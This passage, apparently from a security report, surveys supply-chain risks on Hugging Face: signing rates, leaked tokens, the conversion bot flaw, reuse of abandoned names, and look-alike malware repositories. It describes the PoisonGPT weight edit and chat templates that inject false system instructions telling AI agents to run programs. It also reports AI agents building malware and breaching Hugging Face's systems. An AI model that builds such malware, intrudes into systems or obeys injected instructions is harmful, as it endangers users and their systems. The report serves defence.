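The high share of invalid signatures isn't evidence of forgery. For Maven Central and PyPI, the researchers could fetch many signers' public keys and see why signatures failed. On Maven Central the most common problem was an expired key, which affected 15.0% of the signatures from 2023. The researchers counted these as failures even if the key had been valid on the day of signing. On PyPI the most common problem was a public key that they couldn't find.

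They could not make the same diagnosis for Hugging Face without its users' public keys, which the company's engineers declined to give them. A signature that the site marked "Unverified" might be a forgery, or it might come from a developer whose computer signs every commit automatically and who never registered the key with Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company could tell which was more common.

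### What a signed commit covers

Publishers sign individual commits on Hugging Face, whereas they sign finished packages on the other three registries. A Hugging Face repository can contain both signed and unsigned commits.

Suppose a thief with a stolen token uploads altered weights to Northlab/Base on Monday in an unsigned commit. On Tuesday, a Northlab engineer who hasn't noticed the upload corrects a spelling mistake in the model card and signs that commit. The newest commit has the "Verified" mark, although nobody at Northlab has approved the weights.

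Each git commit records the state of the whole folder, so the engineer's signature technically covers the altered weights, and nobody could swap them afterwards without creating a different commit. But the engineer only meant to approve a spelling correction. For this reason, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* treats a commit signature as evidence that a change is authentic, and warns that mixing signed and unsigned commits weakens the guarantee for the package. Users would be better served if the publisher signed the complete set of files at release.

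The researchers suggest that this unusual arrangement may be one reason so few people on Hugging Face sign. They also raise the more basic possibility that it isn't yet clear what an effective signature for a model should cover.

### Mandates, tools and publicised attacks

The researchers couldn't assign developers to registries at random, so they used a quasi-experiment to find out why signing rates differ so much. A quasi-experiment compares groups that are already under different conditions. This one works only if developers on the different registries would otherwise behave alike. For policy changes and attacks with a known date, they also looked for a shift in the daily signing rate within six months.

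Signing rates were associated with registry policy. Maven Central and PyPI offer the clearest comparison because both used PGP signatures. Developers signed nearly everything on Maven Central, which required signatures, and almost nothing on PyPI, which discouraged them. Signing on PyPI also fell after March 2018, when the site removed parts of its pages that had encouraged signatures. On Docker Hub, signing rose after September 2019, when the site began to show more information about where images came from.

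The before-and-after tests are weaker evidence than the comparison between sites. After PyPI's change in 2018, the signing rate on Docker Hub also shifted by a statistically significant amount. It's hard to see why a decision about Python packages would have caused that, so the test evidently picks up some unrelated drift. Maven Central can't be tested this way because its signing requirement began ten years before the data.

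Dedicated signing tools were associated with better signatures, but not with more of them. Docker Hub's built-in tool creates the signature for the user and rejects bad ones. Every signature there was counted as valid, partly because the researchers could detect only whether a signature existed and treated each one as good. Preventing broken signatures is still useful, but even with this tool available, the signing rate was only 1.0%.

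Two publicised attacks were not followed by a statistically significant change in signing on the registries that the researchers tested. The first was a breach of Docker Hub in April 2019, after which more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts. The second was the SolarWinds attack, one of the largest ever made through a software supplier, which became public in December 2020. The researchers counted a result as significant only if the probability of chance alone producing it was below 1%, after adjusting for the number of tests. Three of the comparisons came out at 2.1% and would have passed the more usual 5% threshold. The effects were small in any case, so the finding rules out a large increase in signing but not a slight one.

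Developers who had signed once were much more likely to sign again. On Hugging Face, 0.07% of all commits were signed, but the chance of a signature was 15.10% if an earlier commit in the same repository had one. The researchers take this as evidence that getting started is the hard part. It could also mean that some developers like to sign and others don't, in which case helping a reluctant developer sign once might not change much.

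The researchers acknowledge that none of this proves cause. The causal evidence is even weaker for Hugging Face, which they left out of the before-and-after tests for lack of signatures. They also point out that many of its models come from academics, who have little incentive to follow secure engineering practices. A rule that works for Java programmers might meet more resistance on Hugging Face.

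They nevertheless recommend that other registries require signatures and provide good tools for making them. None of the four registries did both, so the combination was untested. The tools would matter a great deal, because if Hugging Face had copied only Maven Central's requirement and had the same failure rate, more than a quarter of its signatures would have failed verification, and users would soon have learned to ignore the warnings.

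## Researchers' demonstrations of account takeover, name reuse and imitation

Hardly anyone on Hugging Face signs their models, so users mostly rely on the account name in a model's address to tell who published it. Between 2023 and 2025, security researchers showed that they could publish from well-known accounts, claim names that earlier owners had given up, and publish an altered model under a name almost identical to a known publisher's. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, and some of their reports are sensational in tone. But several of the hosts and publishers they warned made changes in response, which suggests that the problems were real.

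### Exposed access tokens

A Hugging Face access token with read permission lets a program download whatever the token's owner can see, including private models, and one with write permission also lets it upload, change and delete files. Developers sometimes paste a token into a script for convenience and then publish the script with the token still in it.

In November 2023, Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, searched public files on GitHub and Hugging Face for text in the format of a Hugging Face token (*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, 2023). Lanyado then used Hugging Face's API to check whether each token still worked, who owned it, and what it allowed.

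The search found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's repositories. These gave write access to the repositories for Meta's Llama 2, the language model BLOOM from the BigScience Workshop, and the Pythia models from EleutherAI, a research group. All three organisations had models with millions of downloads. Lanyado created a repository called "test" in Meta's account to prove that the access was real, but reports no changes to existing models.

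Users trusted files under Meta's name because only people at Meta were supposed to publish there. But Hugging Face accepted uploads from any program with a valid token, so when someone with publishing rights left a token in a public file, anyone who found it could publish as Meta.

The tokens also gave access to more than ten thousand private models and let Lanyado alter 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. An attacker could have used those datasets to harm models that other people had yet to train.

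Many of the organisations, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware, revoked their tokens on the day they heard from Lanyado. Hugging Face fixed a related fault that had still let a retired type of organisation token read private models.

Lanyado complained that Hugging Face was not actively protecting users who had exposed their tokens, and urged it to scan constantly for exposed tokens. But Vumetric's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens offered full access to Meta's Llama 2* (2023), a summary of news coverage, reports that Hugging Face already had a tool that alerted users to exposed tokens. Some users may have ignored the alerts, and the tool may not have covered files on GitHub.

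Most of those tokens have presumably stopped working by now, but developers still leak credentials. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 public apps on Hugging Face and two similar hosts, using data from September 2024 to December 2025. They found thousands that leaked credentials. In 936 cases the developer had followed the host's instructions for storing secrets, yet the app appeared to print them in a log that anyone could read. The researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed many of the leaks. Secrets stored this way include database passwords and tokens for other services, so presumably only some would let a thief replace a model.

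Gu and colleagues also found that Hugging Face did not cancel one kind of login token when an app changed owners. An attacker could create a token before the transfer and use it afterward to get into the new owner's app.

Developers who publish without a stored token have one less token to leak. Those who still use tokens sometimes have to replace them through no fault of their own. Hugging Face, for example, advised users to replace their tokens as a precaution after an intrusion into its systems in July 2026 (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

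### The conversion bot

An attacker may not need a publisher's token if the publisher trusts a bot. In February 2024, the AI security company HiddenLayer released *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, about a service that Hugging Face had set up to make models safer.

Because older PyTorch files can contain malicious code, Hugging Face wanted people to switch to Safetensors and offered to convert their files. A visitor could enter the address of any public repository with a suitable PyTorch file, even one they did not own. The service opened the file and saved the weights in the new format. An official bot account, SFconvertbot, then sent the result to the repository as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

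The service was vulnerable because it opened PyTorch files in the ordinary way, which runs any code inside them. An attacker could hide code in a model, ask the service to convert it, and so run that code on the machine that held the bot's access token. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the Safetensors library, had listed this flaw in the conversion program almost a year earlier.

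HiddenLayer first tried the attack on its own copy of the service. The hidden code ran, but the conversion failed because the service rejected any converted file whose size differed from the original's by more than 1%. However, the attacker's code ran before the size check and could switch it off. HiddenLayer then converted a malicious test file on the live service, received a pull request from the bot, and made the service contact a server outside Hugging Face.

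HiddenLayer did not take the bot's token, but a program that can read a token and contact an outside server can also send the token to that server. A thief could then have sent pull requests in the bot's name to any repository on the site.

HiddenLayer also claimed that an attacker could change the service to make it tamper with every model it converted afterwards. The evidence for this is weaker, because HiddenLayer tested it on its own imitation of the service, built on Hugging Face. The change remained after the researchers refreshed the page, but they did not show how long it would last on the real service.

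Owners had good reason to accept the bot's pull requests, which came from an official account and offered a safer version of the model. They also could not judge the new weights by looking at them. The only pull request Google had accepted on one popular image model came from the bot. Google had rejected another that would have changed the model's README, which, unlike the weights, a person can check by reading. The model was downloaded 3.8 million times in the month before HiddenLayer's report.

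By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions across the site. This figure is a rough guide to how many repositories an attacker might have reached, but it doesn't measure how many contained tampered files. HiddenLayer saw no sign of tampering in Google's image model and did not report checking the other repositories.

HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing its report so that the company could close the service or add safeguards. The report does not describe a fix. In 2026, Gu and colleagues mentioned the flaw as a past incident.

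Owners who accepted a conversion can still check it by using a program to load both files in an isolated environment and compare every weight. A change of format should not alter any of them. This check only works if the owner still has the original and trusts it. It would not work for a quantized copy, whose weights are supposed to differ.

### Names that change hands

A publisher whose access tokens are secure can still lose control of a model's address by giving up the account name in it. Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* drew attention to this risk in October 2023, under the name "AIJacking". Liav Caspi, a co-founder of the company, told the technology news site The Information that hundreds of thousands of apps relied on models from an account called ai-forever, and that an attacker could quickly have corrupted them. He was estimating how many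 apps an attacker could have reached, not how many were attacked.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. They work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Suppose Northlab shuts down and deletes its account and models. Programs that try to download Northlab/Base now get an error. A stranger can then register "Northlab", create a model called "Base", and upload whatever they like. The error disappears, so a developer who had planned to investigate it may no longer do so.

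Alternatively, suppose another company, Southlab, buys Northlab and moves the model to Southlab/Base. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so customers' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to edit them. An administrator later deletes the empty Northlab account. The redirect works until a stranger registers "Northlab" and creates a new "Base" there. Hugging Face then delivers the stranger's model, even though the genuine one is still available from Southlab.

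| | Northlab deletes the model with its account | Northlab moves the model, then deletes its account |
|---|---|---|
| Response at the old address | Error 404 (not found) | Code 307 (redirect to the new address) |
| What users notice | Their programs can't fetch the model | Nothing |
| After a stranger claims the name | Programs fetch the stranger's model | The redirect stops, and programs fetch the stranger's model |
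| How a developer could spot the risk beforehand | The owner's page is missing | The address leads to a different owner, and the old owner's page is missing |

SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* points out that an attack on a transferred model may arouse less suspicion because programs that use the model keep working. The attack is also harder to prevent through ordinary maintenance, since developers tend to fix programs that have stopped working.

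### Cloud catalogues and open-source projects

Many companies deploy Hugging Face models through a cloud provider's catalogue and may never visit Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano tested whether they could reach such companies by claiming the name of a deleted account.

Customers of Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI models, can deploy Hugging Face models in a few steps from a catalogue called Model Garden. A green check mark beside a model meant that Google had verified that it could run on Vertex AI. The researchers looked up the listed models' owners and found that several no longer existed on Hugging Face, although their models still had the check mark.

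The researchers registered one of the missing names and created a model at the old address. They put a reverse shell in the model, a program that connects from the victim's machine to the attacker's and lets the attacker send commands. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the container running it, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of Google Cloud.

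A customer could easily have taken the check mark to mean that Google vouched for the model. Google had verified only that the model would run, and evidently had not since checked whether its owner still existed.

The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which also offers a catalogue of Hugging Face models. Saraf and Balassiano registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model with a reverse shell. They gained the permissions of the endpoint, the running service that hosts the model, and described this as a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code after each test and do not report that anyone else deployed it.

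Both tests relied on malicious code, which a scanner might have caught, but an attacker could have used the same abandoned names to deliver altered weights.

The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist, marks them "verification unsuccessful", and prevents customers from deploying them to Vertex AI. This should catch most abandoned names before an attacker registers them. But a scan that only looks for missing owners would miss a name that someone registers within hours of its release, before the next scan. The researchers also warned Microsoft and Hugging Face. Neither their report nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions a change by either company.

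The same problem can affect other catalogues. Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, offers thousands of models from Hugging Face, and Saraf and Balassiano found that several of them had reusable names.

The researchers also searched GitHub for programs that fetch models from Hugging Face, extracted the models' addresses, and checked whether anyone could register the owners' names. They found thousands of open-source projects that used addresses with available names, including popular projects and some from prominent organisations. Some of the affected projects still worked normally because their models had been transferred rather than deleted.

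"Thousands" is hard to interpret without knowing how many projects Saraf and Balassiano searched or how many people still run the affected ones. Some of the code may be abandoned. But the researchers also found reusable addresses in model cards, documentation, example notebooks and default settings, and a developer who copies an old example could bring such an address into a new product. They advise developers to search their own code for these addresses, pin the versions they use, and keep copies of important models in storage they control.

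### What happens to a released name

It is unclear whether Hugging Face has fixed this problem. After discussing it with the companies, Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that it was complex to solve and that the risk remained. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* explains who may rename or transfer a repository, but not what happens to an account name after its owner gives it up.

In the forum thread *How to change your username*, someone asked in mid-2026 about renaming an organisation. Another user, who does not work for Hugging Face, checked its documentation and earlier staff answers. They found that Hugging Face promises to redirect the old address when an owner renames or transfers a single repository, but they found no such promise for a renamed organisation. They also found nothing on how long any redirect would last or whether the company reserves the old name.

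An earlier forum exchange suggests that Hugging Face does not always reserve a name after an account stops using it. MaxwellMeyer had a personal account called PramaLLC and wanted an organisation to have that name instead. A staff member renamed the personal account and told the user that the organisation could now change its name. Since the same person had both the account and the organisation, this doesn't prove that a stranger could have claimed the name just as quickly.

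GitHub prevents some reuse of old repository addresses. According to its *Username reference*, when a user renames an account, GitHub permanently retires the combination of owner and repository name for some repositories, including public ones that people copied more than 100 times in the week before the change. A newcomer may be able to register the old account name but can't recreate those repositories at their old addresses.

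A similar rule on Hugging Face would stop a stranger from creating a new Northlab/Base, if it covered deleted accounts as well as renamed ones. It would need a sensible threshold, because a model with few downloads may still be important to the hospital or factory that uses it. Hugging Face could also retire every address that has ever held a public model, but this would make some names permanently unavailable.

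Names can also clash while both owners are active. Hugging Face forms each hosted app's web address by joining the owner's name and the app's name with a hyphen. Gu and colleagues noticed that account names can also contain hyphens, so northlab/vision-demo and northlab-vision/demo would both become "northlab-vision-demo". An attacker could exploit the clash to insert malicious code into other websites that display the original app. This affects apps rather than downloads of model weights.

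### PoisonGPT

The 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration did not require a stolen token or an abandoned name. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin explain how they made the model at their company, Mithril Security. They started with GPT-J-6B, an open language model from EleutherAI, and changed what it said about the first moon landing.

They used a published method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. A language model contains large tables of weights, and ROME treats one of them as a kind of lookup table that takes a list of numbers representing a subject and returns a list representing facts about it. If the table is a matrix W, ROME replaces it with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers and uvᵀ is the table made by multiplying every number in u by every number in v. ROME chooses u and v to change the output for one subject while affecting other subjects as little as possible.

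After the edit, the model identified Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon, but it still answered another of the researchers' questions correctly. The researchers uploaded it under the account name "EleuterAI", which lacks the "h" in EleutherAI.

Huynh and Hardouin then ran the original and the poisoned model on ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements about groups of people. The models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%, so the researchers concluded that if the original passed a safety check based on this benchmark, the poisoned model would too.

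ToxiGen has nothing to do with astronauts, so the original and edited models would be expected to score nearly the same on it. Huynh and Hardouin say that ROME leaves a model accurate on everything except the chosen prompt, but one benchmark can't establish a claim that broad. By their own account, a model edited with ROME to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome will also answer related questions as if the tower were there.

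A benchmark about space travel might well have caught the false answer, but the tester would have had to choose that subject. Suppose a model can answer questions about ten million facts, an attacker changes one, and a tester checks 10,000 at random. The chance of checking the changed fact is one in a thousand. A tester who suspects a particular falsehood is far more likely to find it, but a user who downloads a general-purpose model rarely suspects one.

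A tester who has a trusted copy of the original can compare the two files and see immediately that they differ. Benchmarks can still show whether a model is good enough for a task, but they are a poor substitute for provenance because a model can score well without being the one its page describes.

Huynh and Hardouin also argued that if Hugging Face tested every model before publishing it, the site would struggle to block malicious models without also blocking harmless ones. That seems right, since ordinary fine-tuning can easily change a score by more than the 0.1% difference in this case.

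Mithril also argued that it would not be enough for developers to publish their data and training code. Even someone who could afford to repeat the training would get different weights because of randomness in the hardware and software. Mithril had a commercial interest in this argument because it was developing a product to link weights to the data and code that produced them.

Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly admitted that the model was malicious. There is no indication that the company would otherwise have detected it.

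The demonstration provides little evidence of how many people a misspelled name would fool. According to the AI Incident Database, the page had a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but the warning did not mention that the model spread disinformation. A real impostor would leave out the warning, and Mithril did not report how many visitors mistook the account for the genuine one.

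Huynh and Hardouin thought this kind of impersonation was easy to defend against. It depends on a user's mistake, and Hugging Face let only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account. But later that year, Lanyado found a token that could write to EleutherAI's repositories. An attacker could have used it to publish the edited model under the correctly spelled name.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), a study of AI coding assistants, tested whether language models could name the owners of popular GitHub projects. It reports that the models invented the owner for 92% of recently trending repositories, and that some of the resulting addresses were free for anyone to register. The same might happen with recent models on Hugging Face, although the experiment concerned GitHub.

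### Possible attacks and actual ones

These demonstrations show that certain attacks worked on certain dates, but they are weak evidence of how often anyone carried them out. Lanyado counted tokens that a thief could have used, and only Hugging Face's access records could show whether anyone did. HiddenLayer wondered whether somebody had already compromised the conversion service but offered no evidence that this had happened.

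Saraf and Balassiano's study of reused names would have missed successful attacks because they looked only for addresses whose owners had gone and whose names were still free. If an attacker had already registered one of those names, it would no longer have been free, so their search would not have found it. Hugging Face could find such cases by checking its records for account names that have had more than one owner, then looking at what the newer owners uploaded.

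## Recorded attacks through look-alike repositories and compromised accounts

Outsiders can't search Hugging Face's account records, so much of what they know about real attacks comes from security researchers who find malicious repositories while they are still public. In 2026, researchers reported several cases in which attackers presented malware as a model from a well-known family.

### The false Privacy Filter

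In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text. The genuine repository is openai/privacy-filter, according to The Hacker News (2026). By May 7, a look-alike repository had appeared at Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

The two model names were identical. The account name was plausible because "OSS" is a common abbreviation for open-source software and OpenAI had released open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. It did not misspell "openai", so a visitor looking for a dropped letter, as in "EleuterAI", would not have found one.

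HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the impostor copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's genuine PDF about the model. The copy differed from the original only in its instructions to download the repository and run a start-up script.

The script first ran decoy code that imitated model training. It then fetched further instructions from a web page outside Hugging Face, using a function whose name suggested it checked the files' integrity. On Windows, those instructions installed a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without showing an error.

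Because the instructions were on an outside page, the attacker could change what the script did without touching the repository. Pinning doesn't control what downloaded files fetch when they run, so a company that had pinned one version of Open-OSS/privacy-filter would have kept the same files, with the same hashes, while the program they installed could change from one day to the next.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer reported it.

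HiddenLayer also found six repositories under the account anthfu, all uploaded on April 24, with a nearly identical script that contacted the same web page. Five of the six had "GGUF" in their names, so they looked like the converted models that people run on ordinary computers. Their names referred to Qwen, GLM and other model families. Posing as a converted model is a good disguise because people often have to get such models from strangers.

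Some of the accounts that had liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed anthfu. HiddenLayer traced part of the attacker's infrastructure to malware distributed through npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, and thinks the two campaigns may be linked.

### Downloads and victims

HiddenLayer called the fake OpenAI repository's downloads "likely artificially inflated" in the first version of its report, written while the repository was still trending. It later said that both the downloads and the likes were almost certainly inflated. Its evidence therefore doesn't support Fadilpašić's claim, in the TechRadar article *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, that the attackers had distributed the malware to "more than 240,000 computers".

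The evidence is strongest for the likes. HiddenLayer sorted the 667 accounts by the form of their names:

| Form of account name | Accounts |
|---|---|
| First name, last name and three digits | 504 |
| Adjective, noun and four digits | 153 |
| Anything else | 10 |

More than 98% of the names therefore fit one of two patterns. Many real people have names that fit the first pattern, but it is unlikely that hundreds of them liked the same new repository within a day by chance, so someone had probably created the accounts in bulk.

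HiddenLayer published no such breakdown for the downloads, so the evidence that they were inflated is indirect. At 244,000 in 18 hours, the repository would have averaged nearly four downloads a second. A simple program could produce that many, since Hugging Face's counter also includes requests that fetch no weights. Anyone who arranged hundreds of false likes had good reason to inflate the downloads too. But first place in the trending list presumably brought some real visitors, and nobody outside Hugging Face can say how many of the downloads were theirs.

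Even a genuine download did harm only if the user ran the script on a Windows computer whose defences failed to block it. Some downloads may have been repeats by the same person, and others may have come from researchers or automated systems that copy popular models. HiddenLayer gives no estimate of how many computers the malware infected.

Attackers also inflate other measures of popularity. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that the security company JFrog uncovered in late November 2026. The attackers exchanged about 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, among their own GitHub accounts. On Hugging Face, they used 175 accounts to host 3,501 pages that advertised cheats for the game Roblox and led visitors to password-stealing software. They created all the pages on a single day, but most of the accounts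 dated from the year before. An account's age is therefore weak evidence of honesty if the account has no earlier work.

### False Qwen2 and Llama models

Qwen2, a family of open-weight language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has attracted at least two sets of impostors. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed Qwen2 model, uploaded in March 2026, that gave the attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. It had no weights, only a file of 10.2 kilobytes. Even a language model with half a billion weights takes up about a gigabyte, so the file size would have exposed the fraud to anyone who checked. The repository still gained 108 downloads in three days. When the malware's discoverers looked at Hugging Face's malware scans, some had returned "No issue" and the rest were still waiting to run.

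A larger campaign began in September. The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads in total, according to Antipov (2026), *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab.

The attackers presented their repositories as small test versions of Qwen2 and aimed them at people who run models on GPU servers. An administrator setting up such a server might well load a tiny model first to check that everything works, and pay little attention to who made it.

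Some genuine models need custom code, which a widely used loading library runs only if the user turns on a setting called "trust_remote_code". The attackers relied on people turning this setting on. The most popular of their repositories, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its code installed a program that used the server to mine cryptocurrency for the attackers, and some versions also gave them remote access.

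That repository had 28,412 downloads by October 28, but Pluto Security warned that this was not the number of infected servers. There is some direct evidence of harm in this case, though. The attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet had received about $5,000. Pluto Security also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. The campaign evidently had victims, but these observations are not enough to count them.

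The campaign continued after Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the accounts involved in the first wave. Within days, 19 new repositories appeared. By the time Pluto Security published its findings, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular one, but a copy was still available from another account.

On November 24 a new account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", a fake Llama model containing a program for stealing passwords and access keys. JFrog found it that month and concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report. The name presented the model as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Thousands of honest people publish such models from little-known accounts, so it did not need to appear under Meta's account.

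Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's keys to a Hugging Face repository, where JFrog found them. The agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody has identified the person directing it. About five hours later, the same account published a fake Mistral model, again without weights. The account had a different name by then, so anyone who had flagged the first name would not have recognised it.

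Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Only two of the 13 appear to have posed as usable models. Nine were small tests, and the names of the other two, "loot" and "lootrepo", suggest they were for storing stolen data.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

Each of these investigations began with one suspicious repository. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, instead searched all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub on November 26, 2026, and found five malicious ones. All five were GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid.

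A GGUF file contains a chat template as well as the weights. The template is a short program that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. An attacker can edit the template to add instructions the user never sees, without changing the weights.

The three models from timdedid had altered templates aimed at AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. If the user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template added a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a program.

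Mir2k's two models each had a Windows program hidden after the weights, at the end of the file, which software that loads GGUF files does not read. Their templates were clean at first, but on November 26 the account holder rewrote both so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Running the command would start the hidden program, which could steal passwords and control the computer.

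Anyone who pinned an earlier version of a Mir2k model would have had the hidden program but not the instruction that led users to start it. Always fetching the newest version would have brought in both. A reviewer who read the template on the day of the first upload would have found nothing wrong with it.

According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), Mir2k had 14 repositories, 12 of them empty placeholders named after models that people expected developers to release. Hugging Face users could therefore have found Mir2k's page before the genuine publisher had one, leaving them no original to compare it with.

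The two working Mir2k models and all three from timdedid were advertised as "uncensored", which usually means that somebody has altered a model so that it refuses fewer requests. People looking for such a model do not expect to find it on the original developer's page, so they cannot use the easiest check of a publisher's authenticity, which is whether the model is on that page.

Other researchers had demonstrated poisoned templates before anyone found these. Düzgün credits the company Pillar Security with showing the method in July 2025 and cites later laboratory tests by Fogel and colleagues on 18 models. The Safetensors format eliminates one of Mir2k's hiding places, because its loader rejects files with extra data after the weights. But Safetensors models usually also have a chat template in a separate file, which an attacker can poison just as easily.

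The five models had 2,428 downloads by November 27, with 1,488 and 458 for the two from Mir2k and 482 in total for the three from timdedid. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, as Düzgün's report explains, although its headline calls them "victims". The number of infected computers was probably far lower. Many of the Mir2k downloads may have come before the account holder changed the templates, and even afterwards users had to run the suggested command themselves. The timdedid models were dangerous only to someone who had given an agent permission to run commands.

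Hugging Face most likely finished removing the five models on November 29. All five were still online on November 27, when Düzgün published. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, an article by 黃 for the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that Hugging Face had removed them all by November 29, when the download count had reached 2,807. ThreatRoundup's article of December 2 describes the models as online, but as of November 27, so the two accounts don't conflict. Some of the 379 extra downloads may have come from people who had read Düzgün's report and wanted to examine the files.

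### Compromised accounts and Hugging Face's own incidents

These attackers published under names they chose and did not have to break into the accounts of OpenAI, Alibaba or Meta. A thief who could publish from one of those accounts would be much more convincing, and two security incidents at Hugging Face exposed the kind of credentials such a thief would want.

In May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that someone might have accessed secrets that developers had stored with Spaces, its app-hosting service. It revoked a number of Hugging Face tokens among those secrets. The disclosure does not show that anyone used the tokens to replace a model, and neither does Lanyado's discovery of exposed tokens the year before.

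In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems and obtained some internal data and service credentials. Early coverage, such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), attributed the attack only to an unidentified agent system.

Hugging Face reported no evidence that the intruders had modified public models, datasets or apps, and said its container images and published software packages were "verified clean", according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took from roughly July 9 to 13.

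Hugging Face said it had verified that its own software was clean, but for models it reported only that it had found no evidence of changes, which is a weaker result. That result is still meaningful because a hub can compare its current files with hashes it recorded before an intrusion, which most users cannot do. The comparison is reliable as long as the intruders could not also change the recorded hashes.

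A look-alike repository can also lead to a compromised account. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the fake Privacy Filter to replace every password, key and cloud token on the computer, and warned that attackers can use stolen login cookies to get around multi-factor authentication. Some people who try new OpenAI models also publish their own models. If one of them ran the script in May, a thief could later have used the stolen login to upload files from that person's genuine account, and the account's page would not have shown any connection to Open-OSS.

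Outsiders would find a compromised account much harder to confirm than a look-alike repository, because there is no second page to compare with the original. An unexpected upload might come from an attacker, or from an employee who forgot to tell colleagues.

### What scanners can look for

The recorded attacks on model users relied on hostile programs or hidden instructions, which a scanner can at least look for in principle. In practice the hub's scanners often missed them:

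| Case | What carried the attack | What a scanner could look for | Did the hub's scanners warn users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models found in early 2025 | Code that ran on loading | Dangerous function calls | No |
| False Qwen2 model, March 2026 | Code that ran on loading | Dangerous function calls, missing weights | No, though some scans had not finished |
| False Privacy Filter, May 2026 | A script that the user ran | Code that fetches and runs outside instructions | HiddenLayer does not say |
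| False Qwen2 models, autumn 2026 | Custom Python code | Code that installs other software | No |
| False Llama and Mistral models, November 2026 | Custom Python code, plus code in weights files for the Llama | Code that collects passwords and keys | Not for the Mistral |
| Mir2k and timdedid, November 2026 | Chat templates, plus a hidden program in Mir2k's files | Commands in templates, data after the weights | No |

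The misses had different causes. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains that the two models in the first row contained deliberately broken pickle files. The hub's scanner reported an error at the broken part and did not flag the dangerous code before it. A program loading the file would have run that code before reaching the broken part. The models apparently stayed online for more than eight months.

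The scanners from JFrog and Protect AI looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the attackers behind the autumn's fake Qwen2 models used ordinary Python code. Legitimate programs also install software and start background processes, so a scanner has to determine what the code is for.

Once researchers understand a trick, they can update scanners to detect it. Hugging Face improved its detection of broken pickle files after the 2025 discovery. Düzgün released a free tool that examines chat templates and any data stored after the weights, and can rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden parts.

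That tool leaves the weights unchanged. This is the right behaviour for removing a hidden program, but if somebody had edited the weights, as in PoisonGPT, the edit would remain in the cleaned file.

None of these cases depended on altered weights to cause harm, possibly because few criminals bother with them. The people behind these campaigns mostly wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or computing power, which ordinary malware gets them within minutes. Someone who alters a model's answers has to wait for a user to rely on a wrong one, and then find a way to profit from it. Altered weights would be more useful to a propagandist, or to an attacker who wants a coding model to write insecure software.

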